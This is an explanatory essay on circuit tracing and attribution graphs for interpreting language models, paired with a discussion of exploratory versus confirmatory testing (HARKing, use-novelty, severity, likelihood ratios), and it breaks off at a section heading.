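# Circuit tracing as hypothesis generation, and interventions as confirmation

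## How an attribution graph is built

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a language model arrives at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A researcher first computes an attribution graph, which shows the internal units that seem to lead to one output on one prompt and how those units affect each other. The researcher uses the graph to form a hypothesis about the mechanism, then tests it by changing the activity of those units in the real model and checking whether the later steps and the output change as predicted.

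The AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the technique in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They compare the work to biology because a fairly simple training algorithm produces mechanisms that nobody designed, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. Such mechanisms are hard to guess in advance, so researchers have to observe them before experimenting. In a later joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare this observation stage to the cataloguing of finch beaks that helped inspire the theory of evolution.

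### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and every component of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

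Attention, one of the two main components of each layer, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a pattern that sets how strongly the current position draws on each earlier one, then carries a transformed copy of the information to the current position. The head's QK circuit computes the pattern by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each possible source. Its OV circuit, a linear map, transforms and carries the information.

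The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works within a single position. It passes the vector through a large bank of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function, and adds up the results. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model usually normalises the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin".

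### From neurons to features

MLP neurons are hard to interpret, even though they would be the obvious units for a diagram of the computation. A typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so it is unclear which neurons count as active on a given input.

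Sparse dictionary learning avoids both problems by training an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units, often at least 32 times the number of dimensions in the original vector. The training keeps nearly all of these units at zero on any one input. Each unit is called a feature, and the whole set is called a dictionary. Many features each respond to a single recognisable concept. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes, so a "Texas" feature is one whose strongest passages mostly concern Texas. These labels are human summaries and can be wrong.

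A sparse autoencoder, the best-known kind of dictionary, reconstructs the activity it takes in. A transcoder instead takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. Transcoders are more useful for tracing computation because their features replace the MLP's nonlinear step, so the effect of one feature on a later one can be computed with linear algebra.

Researchers now disagree somewhat about how much better features are than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features clearly beat neurons on automated interpretability scores and on measures of the resulting graphs, even after they set all weakly active neurons to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are nearly equivalent to single neurons. In its comparison of graphs with 10 to 100 active units, the range that practitioners use, the Gemma Scope transcoders captured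 more of the computation than a sparsified set of neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. Neurons are therefore probably more usable as units than the original argument implied, although the published case studies use features.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's papers use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. (A CLT can therefore skip steps that the model itself takes layer by layer.) Let x(ℓ) stand for the residual stream at layer ℓ, at one token position. The activations of that layer's features are

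a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc(ℓ) is the direction that one feature responds to. The dot product of that row with x(ℓ) is the feature's preactivation. JumpReLU returns the preactivation unchanged if it is above a threshold, and zero otherwise.

The decoder matrices turn the activations back into an estimate ŷ(ℓ) of the real MLP output y(ℓ):

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

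Each feature thus has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) keeps only the last term of the sum. PLTs are easier to train, and most openly available dictionaries are PLTs.

Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts only the transcoder, so as to minimise the sum of two losses:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

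L_sparsity = λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ) )

In the second, i runs over the features of a layer, and ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to low activity relative to accuracy, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Because tanh levels off at 1, a feature that is clearly on adds about the same penalty however strongly it fires, and the total comes close to counting the active features. Without the decoder length, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

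Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the largest CLT for the research model on about 3 billion tokens and the largest for Haiku on about 16 billion. Training takes considerable compute. They estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

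### The replacement model and its fit

A researcher can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model by replacing the original model's MLP outputs with the CLT's reconstructions of them. The attention layers run as usual, taking their input from the modified earlier layers.

For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test set included only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. One reason for the disagreement is that errors compound across layers. Each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, and the CLT was not trained on such input.

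Normalised reconstruction error is a second measure of fit, where 0% is a perfect copy. The same 10-million-feature CLT had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of about 21.7%, with 235 active. Most of the well-known case studies come from Haiku, whose CLT fits less closely.

### The local replacement model

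A replacement model that often gives the wrong answer is a poor basis for explaining a right one. For each prompt they want to study, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, with three adjustments:

- At every layer and token position they add an error term, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction on that prompt.
- They record the attention patterns of the original model on the prompt and hold them fixed.
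- They do the same with the denominators of the normalisation steps.

After these adjustments, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, though only on that one prompt. The error terms make up for whatever the features miss, so even a dictionary of useless features would give an exact match. The match is therefore no evidence that the dictionary is good or that both models reach the output by the same route. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to the same perturbation, which only experiments on the original model can show.

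Fixing the attention patterns and normalization denominators makes the system simple enough to decompose. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, so each feature's direct effect on another is a sum over linear paths.

### Nodes, edges and a small example

The attribution graph is a map of this local model. It has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, error terms, and output logits. A feature that is active at two token positions appears as two nodes. An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and its weight is

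A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source feature on the prompt. The factor w(s→t) measures how much the target's preactivation rises for each unit of source activation. It adds up every linear path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether the path stays in the residual stream or passes through the OV circuits of attention heads. In symbols,

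w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J(ℓ) is the matrix that describes all the linear routes from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target's input. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. In practice, one backward pass through the model, with gradients blocked at every nonlinear step, gives all the edges into one target without listing the routes. Token embeddings and error terms have no separate activation, so their whole vectors replace the product of a_s and d_s.

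This edge weight is the direct effect of s on t, the part that no other feature mediates. Since everything between features is linear, a feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states in carrying the method over to a model that also takes images. (Where a transcoder has constant bias terms, they come on top.)

An example with invented numbers may help. Let the target be a "say Austin" feature at the last position of the Dallas prompt, and let the residual stream have only two dimensions. A "Texas" feature at the "Dallas" position has activation 4 and decoder vector (1, 2). The target's encoder vector is (0.2, 0.4). The product of the two vectors is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.0. The only route between the positions is one attention head, which passes vectors on unchanged and whose pattern gives the "Dallas" position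 a weight of 0.5. Leaving normalisation aside, w is then 0.5, and the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Suppose that three other nodes also feed the target:

| Source | Activation | w | Edge weight | Share of input, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Error term | – | – | −0.4 | 10% |
| Token embedding | – | – | 0.1 | 2.5% |

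The edges add up to a preactivation of 3.2. If the threshold of the target feature, "say Austin", is 1.5, its activation is also 3.2. Removing the "Texas" feature lowers the sum to 1.2, which is below the threshold, so "say Austin" switches off. The edges account exactly for the preactivation, but because of the threshold, the activation may not fall in proportion.

The graph ends at its targets, which are usually the logits of likely next tokens. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, uses the logits of the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the next-token probability, up to a limit of ten. A target can also be any other single number that depends linearly on the residual stream. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the logit with the score of a linear probe, a simple detector for a chosen concept, so that the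 graph traces what made the concept detectable.

### Influence scores and pruning

On a typical prompt about a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score for each. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, as in the last column of the table. If M is the matrix of these shares, then the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the total over paths of every length is

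B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output logit, or an average weighted by probability if there are several logits.

To continue the example, suppose that the "Austin" logit receives 60% of its input from the "say Austin" feature and 20% directly from the "Texas" feature. The influence of "Texas" is then 0.2 for the direct path plus 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the path through "say Austin", for a total of 0.5. Because the score uses absolute values, it treats a feature that suppresses the output the same as one that promotes it. The edges keep their signs, so a reader of the graph has to look there to tell the difference.

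Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then applies a similar cut to the edges at 98%. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary; they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. A completeness score gives an idea of how much is lost. It measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a 95% threshold left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87.

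### What the graph leaves out

Error terms enter the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. They could not trace the origin of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

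The graph also leaves out inactive features, because it contains only what is active on the prompt. But a feature's inactivity can be central to the explanation. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and a graph of a confident answer doesn't show the suppressed features. Researchers can add them by hand if they already suspect they matter. One way to find candidates is to compare two similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and look at features active in either.

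The most serious omission in the 2025 method is an explanation of why the model attends where it does. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so for attention the graph shows only what information moved from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the completion came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model picked out that word. They say that in many such cases the limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Partly for these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

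Work since mid-2025 has extended attribution graphs to cover attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a head's raw attention score is a product of the query side and the key side. If both sides are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the important heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. To keep the number of possible routes through heads manageable, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. The method also does not automatically show why a head did not attend to competing positions.

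The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University took another approach and replaced the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention whose units have the same role as transcoder features do for MLPs. A graph can then include attention nodes, and for each of them Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of query and key features that explain where it attends. A third approach leaves less to explain by changing the model itself. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) continues training the model so that each token attends to few others.

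None of this has closed the gap. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and the standard open software still builds graphs with fixed attention patterns.

### Interventions and open tools

Researchers use two operations throughout the testing stage. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, most simply by setting its activation to zero. Steering sets the activation to a value the researcher chooses, often a negative or large multiple of its normal value. With a per-layer transcoder, the researcher computes how the change in activation alters the decoder's output and adds that difference to the real MLP's output. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so it needs a more careful procedure called constrained patching, which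 fixes MLP outputs up to a chosen layer.

Most outside researchers use *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays graphs and carries out interventions. Anthropic says that two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it with mentors from the company. Version 0.5.0 works with Gemma 2 (2B), Gemma 3 (up to 27B), Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen-3 (up to 14B) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (20B). Its list includes cross-layer transcoders only for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a second library, Attribute.

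Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features, lets users generate graphs and run interventions in the browser without programming. Since April 2026 it has also generated the OpenMOSS graphs with attention nodes, so far only for the small model Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

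## What makes a test independent of its hypothesis

Researchers who read a mechanism off an attribution graph and then test it by intervening are exploring first and confirming afterwards, as is common in the empirical sciences. How strongly the test supports the mechanism depends on how the test relates to the exploration. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about this since the nineteenth century, mostly with examples from physics, medicine and psychology.

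Exploratory research produces hypotheses by looking for patterns in data, and confirmatory research tests hypotheses. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, compared definitions of the two from several disciplines and found that they largely agree. In a confirmatory study, researchers state a precise hypothesis in advance, test it on data other than those that suggested it, and give up most of their freedom to change the analysis. In an exploratory study they keep that freedom, because it makes unexpected discoveries more likely. Lange and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and a single study can contain both. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, they argue that most published studies of statistical methods are essentially exploratory, including some that look confirmatory.

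### Hypotheses that follow the results

"Hypothesising after the results are known", or HARKing, can make a hypothesis drawn from the results look like one the results tested. *HARKing* (1998), by the psychologist Norbert Kerr, defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing* gives the example of a researcher who analyses several subgroups of participants, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction that presents this effect as a hypothesis. *The Costs of HARKing* compares this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and claims to be a good shot.

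More subtly, the choice of test can depend on the data even when researchers run only one test and had their general hypothesis all along. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test when the questions concern either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context matters. The researcher could explain an effect found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher makes one reasonable comparison, but different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable one.

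Gelman and Loken write the statistic for such a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ(y) stands for analysis choices that depend on the data, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher settles these choices in advance, the statistic is T(y; φ). An ordinary significance level is correct only if the choices are fixed in this way, and is too lenient otherwise. Gelman and Loken stress that they are not accusing anyone of cheating, since the researcher may have run only one analysis. They also don't want to give up exploration. They say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time, as van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) point out in *Preregistering NLP research*. When more data can feasibly be collected, Gelman and Loken recommend a follow-up study with a fixed plan.

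### Independence of the data

Evidence is use-novel for a hypothesis if nobody used it to construct the hypothesis. Philosophers also discuss this idea as prediction versus accommodation. In these terms, a theory accommodates a result it was built to fit and predicts any other result it fits. Mayo (2013) separates use-novelty from two other kinds of novelty, in which a fact is novel because nobody knew it yet or because no available hypothesis already predicted it. The odd behaviour of Mercury's orbit was well known before Einstein developed general relativity, but according to the philosopher Elie Zahar, Einstein did not use it to construct the theory, which would make it use-novel.

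A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), shows why this might matter. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th flip will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before any flip, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The two now hold the same theory about all 100 flips, but the second person's forecast for the last one deserves far more trust. The probability of guessing 99 flips correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so doing it is strong evidence that the second person has a reliable method, strange as that would be. The first person's recitation is no evidence of a method, because that person had already seen the results.

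Marc Lange, another philosopher, objected that the example depends on the flips looking random. If the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads, anyone can see the pattern, so both people will forecast the 100th equally well and accommodation is no handicap. This suggests that the order of theory and data matters only as a sign of something else.

In the account of John Worrall, who has defended use-novelty since the 1970s, a theory usually has a core claim and some free parameters that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, which doesn't fix the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate this wavelength from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the specific claim that sodium light is a wave of this length, but only if there is independent evidence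 for the core. They don't support the core itself, because they were used to set the parameter. If the theory, with its wavelength now fixed, correctly predicts the result of a one-slit experiment, that result supports both the core and the specific claim.

On this view, a test's independence depends on whether anyone needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, not on when the evidence was found or whether the theorist knew about it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall explicitly denies that the time order of theory and evidence matters. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards across the sky. Worrall argues that this motion still strongly supports the Copernican theory, because it follows directly from observing the planets from a moving Earth. Ptolemy's astronomy could fit the same motions only with specially adjusted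 epicycles.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, denies that use-novelty is necessary. If we average a class's test scores and hypothesize that the class average is that number, the hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet the data establish it beyond reasonable doubt. People who reject such support argue that a hypothesis built to fit the data was bound to fit "no matter what". Mayo finds this phrase ambiguous. The procedure would have produced a fitting hypothesis no matter what the scores were, but the hypothesis would not have fit the scores if it were false.

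Mayo's own criterion is severity. Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, requires two things for data to support a hypothesis H:

- H agrees with the data.
- With high probability, H would not have passed the test so well if it were false.

The class average meets both conditions. The HARKed subgroup fails the second, because a search through many subgroups will often turn up an impressive one by chance. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) calls procedures "use-constructed" when they construct a hypothesis from data and then count the same data in its favour, and it uses severity to separate the harmless ones from the rest.

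During the 1919 solar eclipse, astronomers tested general relativity by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight. One set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's figure, and they discarded it on the grounds that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They drew this explanation from those same photographs, but Mayo still considers it severely tested. Robert Hudson has replied that there was legitimate reason to doubt it, and that building a hypothesis from the data is at least a warning sign. Treating it as a warning sign seems sensible in practice, since few hypotheses are as closely tied to their data as an average is.

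### Independence of the instrument

New data help little if the instrument that produces them has the same fault as before. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of the 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, describes how a biologist can rule out such a fault. A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. They could be real structures or artefacts of the microscope. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had platelet slices mounted on a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed under the electron microscope. Slices with striking arrangements of dots then went under a fluorescence microscope, which showed the dots in the same places in the same lettered squares.

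The transmission of electrons and the re-emission of light by a fluorescent dye have almost nothing in common physically. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same pattern of dots when nothing in the specimen corresponded to it. Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of looking at the finished images.

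The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) considers the objection that it takes theory to say two instruments are different, and answers that the argument survives because different apparatus has different backgrounds and systematic errors. This answer works only for errors that do differ. Hacking mentions that most of the dyes used to make cells visible are poisonous, and that a stained cell may show structures created by the preparation. Two microscopes with unrelated optics would both show such a structure in the same stained specimen. They are independent with respect to faults in the optics but not in the staining, so a claim of independence should specify the error it is meant to exclude.

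The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways to check a result when there is only one suitable instrument. Scientists can check that the instrument reproduces a known result, such as the lines of hydrogen on a new spectrometer. They can check that it shows an artefact they know to be present, such as the spectrum of the oil in which they placed a sample. They can also intervene, for example by injecting fluid into a cell under the microscope and checking that the cell changes shape as expected. If it does, this supports both the instrument and the observation, though a fault that affects the cell's image both before and after the injection could still go unnoticed.

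A test can have use-novelty without instrument independence. Until the 1860s, microscopists debated whether the globules they saw in living tissue were real, but the globules were artefacts of the microscopes. A microscopist could have examined a fresh specimen every day, obtaining data that nobody had used to form the hypothesis, without getting closer to the truth.

The reverse case is easier to overlook. Suppose researchers search the results of a drug trial and find that, among patients over 60, those who took the drug have lower cholesterol. They then measure cholesterol again in the same stored blood samples, using equipment that works on a different chemical principle. Agreement would rule out a fault in the original equipment, but not the possibility that the over-60s who took the drug happened to have low cholesterol anyway, because the hypothesis came from these same patients' results.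 The comparison of dense bodies has a similar limit. Since the specimens were chosen for their striking patterns, it showed that the dots in them were real but not how common such patterns are.

### The likelihood ratio

Both kinds of independence matter for the same reason: they affect how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were false. The likelihood ratio compares this with how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true:

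likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false)

Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a change of belief. The odds in favour of the hypothesis after the result are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. As a probability,

P(H | result) = P(H) · P(result | H) / [ P(H) · P(result | H) + P(not H) · P(result | not H) ]

Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.3 and would pass a test with probability 0.9 if true. If it would also pass with probability 0.9 when false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and passing leaves its probability at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3. If it would pass with probability only 0.1 when false, the ratio is 9, and passing raises its probability to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79.

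| P(pass if true) | P(pass if false) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

In the first row the test passes nine times out of ten and is worthless. An extreme case comes from particle physics. In the 1970s, physicists were looking for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction. The original design of one experiment recorded only events that produced a muon, which neutral currents do not. It would have found no neutral currents whether they existed or not, so its ratio was exactly 1 until the experimenters changed the design. (Some results of interventions on language models are guaranteed in advance in much the same way.)

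By the same arithmetic, even a modest chance of a shared fault can limit how much evidence a second instrument adds. Suppose one microscope has shown some dots, and a second look would show them with probability 0.9 if they are real. If they are an artefact, the same microscope will probably show them again, say also with probability 0.9, so looking again has a likelihood ratio of 1. A microscope based on different physics might show the artefact with probability 0.01, for a ratio of 90. But if there is one chance in ten that the artefact comes from something both microscopes share, such as the staining, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.1, and the ratio falls to about 9.

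The denominator of the ratio has to cover every way the hypothesis could be false. Otherwise, it is easy to get a large ratio by choosing a weak rival. Mayo discusses an example in which a single white swan counts as evidence that 90% of swans are white, because it refutes the rival claim that all swans are black. The ratio between these two claims is infinite, but seeing one white swan doesn't rule out that 30% of swans are white.

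Mayo's more basic complaint about likelihood ratios is that the ratio for a given hypothesis and given data is the same whether the researcher proposed the hypothesis beforehand or found it by searching, although a search is far more likely to produce false successes. In a standard example, researchers test each of twenty colours of jelly bean for a link to acne. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and no colour has any effect, the chance that at least one colour appears linked to acne is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

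A fuller calculation shows what such a search can and cannot achieve. Start with a belief of 0.3 that exactly one colour is linked to acne, spread evenly over the twenty colours, so that green begins at 0.015. Let a colour with a real link pass its test with probability 0.9, and suppose that only green passes. Compared with no link at all, the ratio for green is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. For each of the other colours it is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, since that colour failed its test. The ratio for the claim that some colour is linked to acne is the average over all twenty:

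(18 + 19 × 0.105) / 20 = 1

The belief that some colour is linked to acne therefore stays at 0.3, but almost all of that probability is now on green, which rises from 0.015 to 0.27. The search has provided no evidence of a link, but it has picked out the one colour worth testing. If green then passes a test on new participants, the belief that green is linked to acne rises to 0.87.

In this case a Bayesian who counts every colour reaches much the same verdict as Mayo, but for a different reason. Mayo thinks it is a mistake to blame a low prior, because selection weakens the test's ability to find errors however believable the hypothesis is. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) accordingly describes a tension between the popular calls for preregistration and any account of evidence that ignores error rates. In *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness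 of evidence?*, Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier try to resolve the tension by offering a Bayesian justification for preregistration. The bigger practical difficulty is that forking paths, unlike jelly beans, can't be counted. Nobody can list all the comparisons a researcher would have made with other data, so neither side can calculate how much to discount the result.

### Whether the distinction matters

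The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that the line between exploratory and confirmatory research is unclear, and irrelevant where it is clear. In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), he examines 17 supposed benefits of preregistration, the practice of filing a time-stamped plan before collecting data. If "confirmatory" just means "preregistered", it is a tautology to say that preregistration makes research credible by marking it as confirmatory. If it means that the hypothesis came before the result, whether a test is confirmatory depends on whose knowledge counts. Suppose a researcher sees data on self-esteem and then finds an older paper proposing that men tend to have higher self-esteem than women. The hypothesis is new to the researcher but not to the field, and the data played no part in forming it.

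Rubin concludes that what matters is epistemic independence, not the order of events, meaning that the hypothesis follows from earlier theory and evidence and not from the result that tests it. Rubin argues that readers can judge this for themselves if researchers explain their reasoning, share their data and materials, and show that the conclusions hold up under other reasonable analyses.

Much of this is convincing, but it counts against time order and does not refute use-novelty. Epistemic independence is close to what Worrall had long defended, and Rubin cites Worrall in support. The remaining dispute is over whether readers can recognise independence from the finished argument alone.

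In Rubin's example, a researcher finds that people's mood improved after a week of eating apples, and only then works out the rationale that vitamin C improves mood and apples are rich in vitamin C. Rubin holds that the result is still a fair test, because no step of the rationale relies on it. But the researcher looked for a rationale that would predict this result. If the apples had made people's mood worse, the researcher might have found an equally good rationale in other established facts, perhaps about sugar. If a plausible derivation is available for either outcome, the researcher is likely to end up with a well-argued and apparently confirmed hypothesis even if it is false. Rubin expects such flexible theorising to be recognisable by its poor rationales, but Gelman and Loken's examples suggest otherwise, since the explanations for opposite results all sound reasonable.

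Rubin's argument about the jelly beans is stronger. Someone who claims only that green jelly beans are linked to acne is making one claim, so they need no correction for the other nineteen tests. The calculation above partly supports this, since the ratio for green is 18 however many other colours were tested. But the prior belief in green was 0.015. A reader who is told that green was the hypothesis all along will probably start higher because, as the economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921, people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some grounds for it apart from the data. HARKing gives the impression of such grounds where there are none. Sharing the data would show readers that nineteen other colours were tested, but not how the researcher would have explained a link for any of them.

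The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, accepts that preregistration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but denies that it helps in Popper's sense or when researchers may deviate from their plans. Mayo accepts that a hypothesis formed after the fact can pass a severe test. A date on a plan is therefore indirect evidence of independence. It is most useful when the analysis left many choices open and readers cannot reconstruct them. It adds very little when, as with the class average, the way the hypothesis was computed already rules out the error.

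## How researchers read a hypothesis from a graph

The calculation behind an attribution graph is fixed, but researchers make many choices to get a hypothesis from the graph. They choose a prompt and a target token, set a pruning threshold, label the remaining features, group them, and choose which paths to report. These are forking paths in Gelman and Loken's sense, since another researcher could reasonably choose differently at each point. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Their introductory example, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", is simple enough to follow through every step.

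### Choosing a prompt and a target

Researchers usually choose a prompt because they already have a question about it. In the Dallas case, Claude 3.5 Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Earlier studies had found evidence of two-step recall in language models, though not in every case. Lindsey and colleagues therefore had two candidate mechanisms in mind before they computed the graph, and they knew that features for Texas would distinguish them.

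The target here is clearly "Austin", but other behaviours have no single obvious token. Lindsey and colleagues studied why Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas. They traced back from the word "I", because Haiku's refusals usually begin "I apologize". They call this a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. It probably is, but a graph for a later word of the same refusal could highlight other features.

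Researchers have even more freedom in choosing which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", drawn from the roughly one prompt in four on which the graphs gave them satisfying insight. Even in those cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and selecting cases does little to weaken that claim if the later test is sound. But because researchers keep the cases whose graphs they can understand, the published graphs are not evidence that language models generally compute in intelligible steps.

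Lindsey and colleagues also say they tried to run validation experiments only after settling on a case. If they kept to this, they chose cases based on their graphs, which is much less worrying than choosing them based on their test results.

### Setting the pruning threshold

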